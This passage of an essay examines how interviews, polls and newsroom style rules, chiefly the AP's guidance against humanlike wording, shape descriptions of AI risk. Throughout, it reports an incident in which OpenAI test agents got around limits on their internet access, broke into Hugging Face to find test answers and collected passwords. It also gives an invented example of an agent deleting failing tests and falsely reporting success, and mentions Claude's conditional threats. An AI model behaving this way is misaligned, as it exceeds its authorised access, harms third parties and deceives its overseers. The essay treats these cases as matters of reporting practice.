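Interviews can bring out the reasoning behind a metaphor, most of which a one-line metaphor leaves out. *Method, Mind, and Morality* combines 57 interviews with a computer analysis of news and social media. The interviewees were 44 people who worked in AI, not ordinary members of the public. They were mainly managers, data scientists, researchers and engineers, and one of the paper's three researchers had found them through LinkedIn. Thirty interviews took place in 2021 and 27 in 2023, with 13 people interviewed both times.

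The texts were 371,312 English-language newspaper articles from January 2018 to June 2024 and about 1.4 million posts from verified Twitter accounts up to April 2023. The researchers used software to find groups of words with related meanings and gave the groups names such as "Dystopia", "Killer Robots" and "Vacuums". They call these groups atomic frames, but describe them as building blocks that people can combine. A group of words about killer robots doesn't show what caused the problem or what anyone should do about it, so it is closer to a topic than to a frame in Entman's sense. The researchers used earlier versions of these groups to choose subjects for the interviews.

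Two of the three main disputes they found were about method and morality. On method, participants disagreed about whether experts should build rules into AI or let it learn from data. A manager called Diana in the study complained that people who rely on data "just want to predict" and no longer care about cause and effect. On morality, participants disagreed especially about whether to slow AI down or speed it up. They tended to emphasize either the benefits or the risks, and some didn't want to discuss the question at all. One of them, Sergio, said he switches off completely when he hears a word like "catastrophic". Alarming language may therefore drive some people away from a story instead of frightening them.

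The dispute over whether AI has a mind is closest to the metaphors in the news. Views ranged from AI as a tool to AI as something like a coworker. Sergio called the coworker idea "more a marketing ploy" than a reasonable claim. Raymond thought a chatbot might qualify as an "early proto-entity". Diana was unsure what to make of it: "I love it, but it scares me at the same time."

Raymond also used an image related to imprisonment when he mocked the plan to build something smarter and more powerful than people and then enslave it, asking "how well has slavery worked out in the past?" In his version, injustice to the captive is also what makes it dangerous. Charles reversed the roles, citing the film *WALL-E*, in which he thought humans had become slaves to technology. Ryan, a researcher at a leading AI company, rejected the image of AI as either a rebel or a prisoner, describing it as a "cacophony"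 of millions of personalities that probably had no overarching goal.

People can call AI a tool and still think it's dangerous. Raymond worried that someone "evil and creative" could do great damage with tools that obey every command, and wanted an AI that could say, "No, I'm not doing that." News stories about rogue AI usually present disobedience as the danger, but Raymond thought it could also be a safeguard. The Hugging Face record includes an example of this, in which some of OpenAI's agents refused to join the attack.

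The interviewees also disagreed about who is responsible when AI causes harm. Simon said in 2021 that systems consist of "bits on bits on bits on bits", so nobody is accountable for the whole. In 2023 he attributed bias to the data. Paul had served on an international organization's AI ethics committee that broke up without agreeing on any standard, partly because some members were frustrated that they couldn't treat AI as a moral agent. He thought that an AI that only follows instructions can't be "an agent of evil", and that whoever gave the order is to blame. Alan Woodward said something very similar about OpenAI's agents in 2026.

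One researcher coded all the interviews, so there is no measure of agreement between coders, though the researchers argue that such checks can be unsuitable for interpretive work. The interviews are good evidence of how people can reason from an image of AI, but they can't show how many members of the public reason that way, because the researchers didn't try to recruit a representative sample.

### What pollsters asked, and when

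Opinion polls can estimate how many people are worried, but respondents usually choose from fixed answers rather than describe how they picture AI. The Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey is a useful starting point because it collected Americans' views on AI well before the latest incidents. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) analyzed its 2023 data in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* and found broad support for regulation.

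The researchers separated softer measures, such as slowing AI development, from stronger ones, such as banning some kinds of advanced AI. People who saw more risk in AI were more likely to support both, as were people who trusted government more. People who trusted AI companies or the technology more were less likely to want restrictions. Like the link between thieves and distrust, these are associations within a single survey. The survey does show that many Americans already wanted AI regulated three years before anyone called OpenAI's agents "rogue".

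The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research surveyed 2,140 adults in late September 2026. Labow reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) that 64 percent thought AI was developing too quickly and only 8 percent too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73 percent of respondents were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival, and 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and were optimistic about its scientific uses.

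None of these figures measures belief in an escaped or rebellious AI. Someone who wants AI "under human control" may be thinking of the Hugging Face agents, or may want a doctor to check a computer's diagnosis. People can be "concerned" about human survival without thinking extinction is likely, because even a small chance of it would worry many. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, commented on the poll that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans, which is the threat that monster and escape metaphors describe.

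British pollsters asked questions closer to the coverage, but their questions have similar problems. On September 10, YouGov's *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human* (2026) asked whether AI ending all human life was a realistic prospect. A person could answer no and still believe that OpenAI had lost control of its agents.

Two weeks later, YouGov's *How much confidence, if any, do you have in artificial intelligence* (2026) asked about AI companies' ability to "control their models and prevent them from being used to hack confidential data". The question covers both a company failing to control its models, as OpenAI did in July when its agents acted against Hugging Face without a hacker directing them, and people misusing a model. Respondents with little confidence could have had either problem in mind.

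The dates are just as much of an obstacle. The AP-NORC interviews took place more than two months after OpenAI admitted the agents were its own. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, their story about the poll, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) mention several other developments from that period. AI company leaders had called for a slowdown, President Trump had argued against one, and data centers had become an issue in the midterm campaigns. OpenAI had also disclosed more incidents in September.

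A single poll result of 64 percent can't show that opinion changed. A pollster would need to have asked the same question in early July and again soon after the break-in became public. The results would also have to differ by enough to make chance an unlikely explanation, which for two polls the size of AP-NORC's, with its margin of error of 2.9 points, means more than about 4 points.

Publication dates can also mislead. Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) came out on August 19, a month after the break-in became public, but some of its findings come from a poll in competitive congressional districts with results dated July 1. At that time, almost nobody knew that OpenAI's agents were leaving notes for one another.

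Two days later, *The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image So Badly* (Tangermann, 2026) described a Pew Research Center poll as showing that AI skepticism had crossed a symbolic threshold. The same caution applies to this poll, whose interview dates matter more than the date of the headline.

Polls over several years show rising concern about AI, but only among some people. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reported that 42 percent of American liberals were concerned that AI might end humanity in 2023, and 61 percent in its later poll. Among conservatives, the figure barely moved, from 45 to 44 percent. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a similar divide in September, with 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans calling the risks of AI very serious.

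Coverage of escaped or rogue AI doesn't easily explain this pattern, because conservatives could read those stories too. Liberals and conservatives follow different outlets, but Allaham and colleagues' American examples suggest that right-leaning outlets were, if anything, more drawn to stories about AI annihilating humanity. Those examples predate November 2024, and the outlets may have changed since. Still, politics seems more likely to have played a part, with a Republican president opposing a slowdown.

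### Why a match would prove little

Even if polls had shown fear of AI rising in the same week that newspapers began writing about rogue agents, the break-in itself could have caused both the headlines and the fear, whatever words reporters used.

Films are another influence shared by the public and journalists. Some participants in Cheng and colleagues' survey compared AI to the Terminator, and so did readers commenting on Hugging Face's announcement. They could have made the comparison without getting it from the news, and most journalists who use it have seen the same films.

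Most people also have more direct reasons for their opinions. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who spoke to Ortutay and Sanders, said his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* also reported that job replacement was the main fear. Many people can also judge AI from their own use of it. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* found that half of Britons used AI every week despite their concerns, which were mainly about privacy and trust.

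In the metaphor survey, the heaviest users of AI tools scored about 1.5 points higher on trust than people who used none, other things being equal. This gap was much larger than the one for people who called AI a thief. However, people who trust AI also have more reason to use it.

The public can also influence the news. Editors can see which stories attract readers, and if worried people click on stories about rogue AI, editors have a reason to publish more of them. Reporters can also pick up new expressions from the public. *Method, Mind, and Morality* cites reports of children calling AI systems "clankers" and using "That's AI" as an insult, and suggests that young people could spread criticism of AI in their own vocabulary.

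Pollsters also follow the news. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* introduced its findings by citing a series of warnings about AI that week. If pollsters ask about AI mainly after a scare, they will tend to measure worry when it is highest, and alarming news and public fear will seem more closely linked than they are.

News outlets then report the results. Ortutay and Sanders wrote that the risk of AI models evading human control was "once the stuff of science fiction" and had become a more pressing concern. Readers learn that other people are worried and what they are supposedly worried about, although Theusch was talking about trucks, not about AI evading human control.

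A mismatch between the metaphors in the news and the ones people use themselves is also weak evidence that the news metaphors have no effect. Someone who calls AI a calculator may still be more alarmed to read that it "escaped" than that it "left", and few participants in the crime experiments noticed that a metaphor had affected them.

A pollster could learn more by asking people to describe the Hugging Face break-in in their own words and to name where they had heard about it. If many wrote that the AI "escaped" or "went rogue", they would at least have picked up the vocabulary of the coverage. If they also wrongly believed that a copy of the model was loose on the internet, the pollster could check whether people whose news sources had described an escape were more likely to believe this. Cheng and colleagues' original question is also worth repeating, because the answers from 2023 and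 2024 show how Americans pictured AI before the break-in.

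## Newsroom rules for describing AI, and the dispute over them

Editors can't wait for better experiments before deciding how reporters should describe AI. On September 23, 2026, the Associated Press (AP), whose stylebook many newsrooms follow, posted a reminder on X: "Artificial intelligence systems do not think, feel, want or understand." It added that reporters should avoid language that gives these systems human characteristics. *AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown* (Landymore, 2026) collected objections from employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The AP has a strong case for asking reporters to explain what a system did and who built it. Its flat denial that AI systems think, feel, want or understand is harder to defend, and reporters can follow the rest of the advice without accepting it.

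### What the AP asks of reporters

In August 2023, six months after an AP story joked that Bing "itself agreed to comment", Meir announced in *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook* that reporters should avoid giving AI systems human characteristics or gendered pronouns, and should remember that the people who build these systems have their own biases and aims. Most of the guidance was about reporting rather than vocabulary. The AP wanted stories to cover how well a system performs, who makes money from it and whom it might harm, and it warned reporters not to repeat a company's claims about how powerful its technology is without checking them.

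The entries reproduced in AP Stylebook's *AI* describe AI systems as "not conscious" and without "thoughts or feelings". The September post adds that they don't want or understand things. But the AP also uses some human-like verbs in its own definitions, which describe models that "learn" and chatbots that respond to questions. A reporter can't follow the rule by cutting every verb that also applies to people.

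Roush (2026) reported in *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry* that the May 2026 edition added an entry for "AI agent". The AP defines the term as a system designed to act autonomously on behalf of a person or institution, and asks reporters to explain the agent's specific use. A reporter who follows that definition has to find out whom the agent was acting for, which a phrase like "rogue AI" leaves out.

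Some people think the AP is too lenient because it allows "hallucination", the industry's word for false or invented output, as long as reporters explain it. PetaPixel's *AP Stylebook Was Asked to Ban 'Hallucinate' When Referring to AI Mistakes* (2026) reported in August that a Bluesky user had asked for a ban, calling the word "inaccurate" and "industry-friendly".

The AP has separate rules for how its own journalists use AI. MediaPost's *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026) reported in July that journalists may use AI for tasks such as translation, transcription and early research if a journalist reviews the output. White's *AP Updates Newsroom Standards on AI* (2026) listed an AP announcement of updated standards in an October 19 media roundup. The July rules would not prevent a reporter from writing that a chatbot longs to be free.

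### Advice from the trade press

Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'*, an October advice column by Anika Collier Navaroli, quotes the more constructive half of the AP's reminder, in which the AP asks reporters to describe a system's function and performance, name its makers and identify the people it might affect. Navaroli suggests asking colleagues with degrees in statistics or computer science to explain technical points, and reading critics such as Eryk Salvaggio and the linguist Emily Bender. Her main argument, about accountability, is that companies draw attention away from flaws people designed into their software when they present it as human-like, and that journalists who borrow the language make this worse.

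The column's comparison with a child is less convincing. A young relative of Navaroli's connected an iPad to a hotel's Wi-Fi, having learned on an earlier vacation that the password was a last name and room number. Navaroli says nobody would call this going rogue, because it took only pattern recognition and "a ton of motivation". But the hotel wanted its guests to use the Wi-Fi, whereas OpenAI had cut off its agents' direct internet access. Motivation is also a human characteristic, so a reporter who used this comparison would break the AP's rule.

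In November the trade magazine Editor & Publisher ran an opinion piece by Davis, *AI needs a new vocabulary*, which argues that journalists who attribute intentions, motivations and emotions to machines can mislead audiences and exaggerate the threat.

### Eight kinds of human-like wording

Bender and the computing researcher Nanna Inie have proposed such a vocabulary in detail. With a colleague, Zukerman, they studied scientific texts, news articles and company blog posts and sorted the wording that makes AI sound human into eight categories. Glessmer (2026) summarizes their paper in *Currently reading Inie et al. (2026) on “De-anthropomorphizing ‘AI’”*. Bender and Inie (2026) offer substitutes for such wording in *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*. The table gives one example per category.

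| Category | Wording to avoid | Suggested wording |
|---|---|---|
| Cognizer (something that thinks) | artificial intelligence | probabilistic automation |
| Products of cognition | the model shows bias | the model reflects bias |
| Emotion | ChatGPT struggles | none, because they see no accurate way to say it |
| Communication | answer | output |
| Agent | ChatGPT assisted students | the students used ChatGPT |
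| Human role | tutor | a description of what the product does |
| Names and pronouns | who's right? | is the machine output correct? |
| Biological metaphor | the model consumes data | data is used in setting model weights |

Their general advice is to describe what people use the software for and to make those people the subject of the sentence. They also prefer "good for" to "good at", because "good at" implies that the software has a skill.

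Some of these changes have no drawbacks for a writer. "The students used ChatGPT" is as short as the original and presents the students as the ones acting. Others would puzzle newspaper readers, and Bender and Inie admit that some are clunky and that "probabilistic automation" doesn't fit everything sold as AI. The last substitute in the table, "Data is used", removes the image of a hungry model but works against their aim by leaving out who used the data. "The company used the data to set the model's weights" would include that.

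Their phrase for an AI agent is "probabilistic, unverified software manipulator", which they like partly because its acronym sounds disgusting, though they are open to better ideas. The phrase isn't neutral, since "unverified" is a criticism and "manipulator" in everyday English means a scheming person.

Rules against describing AI in human terms also fit some metaphors in AI risk news better than others. They clearly apply to a prisoner who longs for freedom. But a reporter could compare an AI to a beast off its leash without giving it any human traits. The rules are even harder to apply to "escape," because the word doesn't always imply desire, as when gas escapes from a pipe. An editor who objects to "AI escapes" needs a better reason than the AP's rule, such as that the model never left the company's computers.

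### Two sentences rewritten

An invented story about a medical chatbot might include this sentence:

> The clinic's AI assistant understood the patient's question but hallucinated the dose.

By Bender and Inie's rules, it would become something like this:

> From the patient's text input, the clinic's conversation simulator produced an undesirable output, a dose ten times too high.

The new version doesn't suggest that the software grasped the patient's situation, so it gives readers no reason to trust the rest of its advice. It also gives the size of the error, though a reporter could have done that in the original. But it loses the useful information that the reply was about the right drug and only the number was wrong, which "understood the question" had loosely conveyed. "Undesirable" is also vaguer than "wrong". A reporter could solve both problems by writing that the chatbot's reply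 named the right drug but gave ten times the correct dose.

The second invented sentence is about an agent that writes software:

> The AI agent wanted a passing score, so it deleted the failed tests and lied to the engineers.

The rewritten version might be:

> The company's probabilistic, unverified software manipulator, whose success condition was a passing score, deleted the failed tests and output a false report.

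Bender and Inie's substitute for "goal", "success condition", is an improvement here because it prompts a reader to ask who decided that a passing score was all that mattered. Anyone with the log can also check that the report was false, but "lied" distinguishes concealment from a mistake. If the agent had written beforehand that the engineers must not find out about the deleted tests, "output a false report" would understate the evidence. *The agent's report concealed the deletion* would convey the concealment without describing a feeling.

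### The objections

Alan Rozenshtein, a member of technical staff at Anthropic, doubted that a style book should make "such confident metaphysical pronouncements". Whether AI systems understand anything is disputed, and an editor who declares that none do is taking a side, just as a reporter would be by writing as plain fact that Claude understands its users. The AP could instead have told reporters that they usually can't establish what a system thinks or feels, so they shouldn't report it as fact. That would change very little in their stories, and the AP wouldn't have to defend a theory of mind.

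Darth Sahara (2026), in *Можно ли говорить, что ИИ «думает» и «понимает»?*, an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reads the AP's rule in roughly this way, as a recommendation to describe observed behavior. This is generous, since the AP's sentence contains no such caution. The article's own example also shows how hard the practice is, because it replaces a system that "understands the task" with one that correctly interprets the request, and interpreting is also a mental act.

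An older and better model for the rule comes from the computer scientist Drew McDermott, whom Bender and Inie (2026) quote in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*. In 1976, McDermott complained about researchers who named the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND". He advised them to call it "G0034" and then see whether they could convince anyone that it implemented some part of understanding. This puts the burden of proof on the person claiming that a program understands, but leaves open whether it does. Bender and Inie go further, holding that even flawless performance of a task associated with intelligence doesn't make a system intelligent.

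Henry Shevlin, a philosopher and AI ethicist at Google DeepMind, pointed out that an AP film review had described the robot Optimus Prime as mourning and loving. People "routinely use mentalistic language without literal commitment", he wrote. They say a car doesn't want to start, or a chess program wants to trade queens. Such language is often both harmless and useful. Someone who assumes the program wants to trade queens can predict its next few moves without reading any code. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of predicting behavior the intentional stance, and it works whether or not the program has an inner life. A reporter who can't use such words may have to replace a clear sentence with a long, obscure one.

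Critics of human-like wording accept some uses of it. In the New York Times essay *These Things Are Computers. Stop Talking About Them Like They're Human*, Weatherby (2026) sees no harm in saying that a dog loves its owner or in addressing a chatbot as "you". He objects to words like "cheating", which he thinks encourage a misleading fear of out-of-control AI. *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies* (DeVrio, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of news writing that similarly distinguished human-like wording used for convenience from wording that really attributes thoughts and feelings to a machine.

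Shevlin's examples don't carry over well to AI, because readers of a film review know that Optimus Prime is fictional and nobody believes that cars have desires. When a writer describes AI in human terms, readers often can't tell how literally the writer means them. The writer may not know either, since *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* describes anthropomorphism as automatic and unconscious, even in people with technical expertise. Some well-informed people do mean these terms literally.

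Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, is one of them. Ball wrote that AIs "clearly think and understand", and that a definition of thinking must be flawed if it excludes systems that can solve Millennium Problems on their own. These are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar prize. According to Landymore, Ball was referring to OpenAI's claim that its models had solved a famous problem, which is itself disputed. But if a person solved such a problem, nobody would hesitate to call it thinking, or ask first what it had felt like. On this view, "understand" is a word for abilities such as explaining an idea and applying it to a new case, and current systems have those abilities. Ball called the desire to avoid human-like language "a pathology". A reporter who follows the AP may indeed struggle to tell readers plainly how capable these systems have become.

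This is a good argument about thinking and understanding, but it doesn't extend to feeling. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* stresses that a system with competence or agency doesn't automatically have experiences or a welfare of its own. The AP obscured this distinction by putting all four verbs in one sentence, so someone persuaded by Ball about "think" might dismiss the whole rule. Landymore's article also blurred it. The full headline is about whether AIs have feelings, and the text refers to an "AI-is-sentient-camp", but none of the three people quoted claimed that AI feels anything.

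All three work for companies that sell AI, and those companies benefit if customers believe that the products understand them, so reporters should name the employers, as Landymore did. But naming an employer doesn't refute an argument, and Rozenshtein's would be just as good if it came from a critic of the industry.

### Minds, responsibility and readers

Supporters of rules like the AP's argue that human-like wording wrongly suggests AI systems have human-like minds, hides who is responsible, and affects readers. The evidence for these claims varies widely.

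The verbs "feel", "think", "understand" and "want" raise different problems of accuracy. There is no accepted test for whether an AI system feels anything, so a reporter who states that a chatbot is lonely is asserting something nobody can check. Whether it thinks or understands depends largely on the definition, and a reporter can usually avoid the dispute by describing the problem it solved. "Want" is the most difficult because it can mean either feeling a longing or just pursuing an aim. Sydney's messages about freedom, written in a role that Kevin Roose had requested, were poor evidence of either. Claude's conditional threats and the logs from the Hugging Face break-in are much better evidence that a system was pursuing an aim, though not that it felt a longing. Accuracy therefore supports a rule against reporting AI feelings as fact, but it doesn't support telling reporters that AI systems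 never pursue aims.

The best reason for a rule is to make clear who is responsible. *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone* (Williams and Tobin-Miyaji, 2026), written for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that human-like language helps large technology companies control the debate about regulation, and that AI systems are "products—not people". One can accept that readers need to know who made a product without settling what minds are or measuring how a verb affects blame. If a company turned off its safeguards before an incident, a story that doesn't say so is missing an important fact.

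Changing the verb alone doesn't identify who was involved or what they did. *The program generated unauthorized network traffic* gives the software no human traits, but it also leaves out the people involved. Readers learn what the company did from *OpenAI's agents went rogue after the company turned off safeguards*, even though it uses the disputed word "rogue." The AP's advice to report who built a system is therefore more useful for accountability than its list of verbs.

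Tech Policy Press' *Choosing Our Words Carefully* discusses a stricter rule proposed by the legal scholar Emily Tucker, who attributes agency only to the people who build and use a technology. This can also mislead readers. Navaroli's column refers to "OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face", which assigns responsibility to the company but could suggest that its employees planned the attack.

The evidence is weakest for effects on readers. Bender and Inie think that human-like language promotes misplaced trust, while Davis thinks it exaggerates the threat. Both could be right about different readers, but experiments have given neither view much support. Human-like wording made little or no difference to most of the answers people gave in the studies by Inie and colleagues, who included Bender, and by Betty Li Hou and colleagues.

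Bender and Inie also point to people who developed delusions while using chatbots, and to research linking frequent romantic exchanges with chatbots to depression. These harms are serious, but they involve people using a product that already calls itself "I", and they don't show that a newspaper's choice of verbs contributed. An editor could still avoid "rogue" as a precaution, since no one has properly tested how the word affects readers, but shouldn't promise that avoiding it will protect them.

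### Reporting a goal that nobody intended

The most important fact in some AI stories is that a system pursued a goal nobody meant it to have. A reporter who can't write "want" needs another way to report this.

Bender and Inie's term "success condition" fits Facebook's bargaining bots, whose behavior followed from a score the researchers chose, but it doesn't fit what happened at OpenAI. Some agents there stopped working on their own tasks and collected passwords that might help the group, though nobody had made that a condition of success. AI safety researchers worry about this kind of gap between the result developers intend and the result a system works toward, and a reporter who uses one term for both can't describe it.

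Reporters can describe a program's goal neutrally by reporting the behavior that reveals it. A program that takes one wrong step may have made an error. If it tries a new route each time engineers block the last one, and stops only when it has a particular file, it is evidently trying to get that file. Reporters can say so without deciding whether the program feels anything, just as engineers call a missile heat-seeking without implying that it likes heat.

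The sentence also needs the conditions under which the system acted and the name of whoever was operating it. For the Hugging Face break-in, a reporter might write:

During a hacking test that OpenAI ran with some safeguards turned off, its AI agents got around limits on their internet access and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the test's answers. OpenAI had not authorized the break-in, and some agents wrote that it might be outside their assignment.

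"To look for the test's answers" states the goal, which the agents' actions and written reasoning support. The wording does not play down the incident, because readers learn that software broke into another company and that the people running it had not authorized this but had removed some of the protections. "Wrote" is safer than "knew" because the log records what the agents wrote, and "knew" would be a claim about what was going on inside them.

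This wording is too long for a headline. A shorter headline, *OpenAI's test agents hacked Hugging Face to find answers*, still includes the operator, the test and the goal, but the article would have to mention the safeguards in its first paragraph.

The same approach produces a much duller sentence for the invented program that downloaded a software library. *During a company's test, an AI program downloaded a file it needed for an assigned repair, after an employee forgot to block outside internet access.* A reader could tell from these two descriptions which event was more serious, whereas the headline "AI escapes" would fit both.
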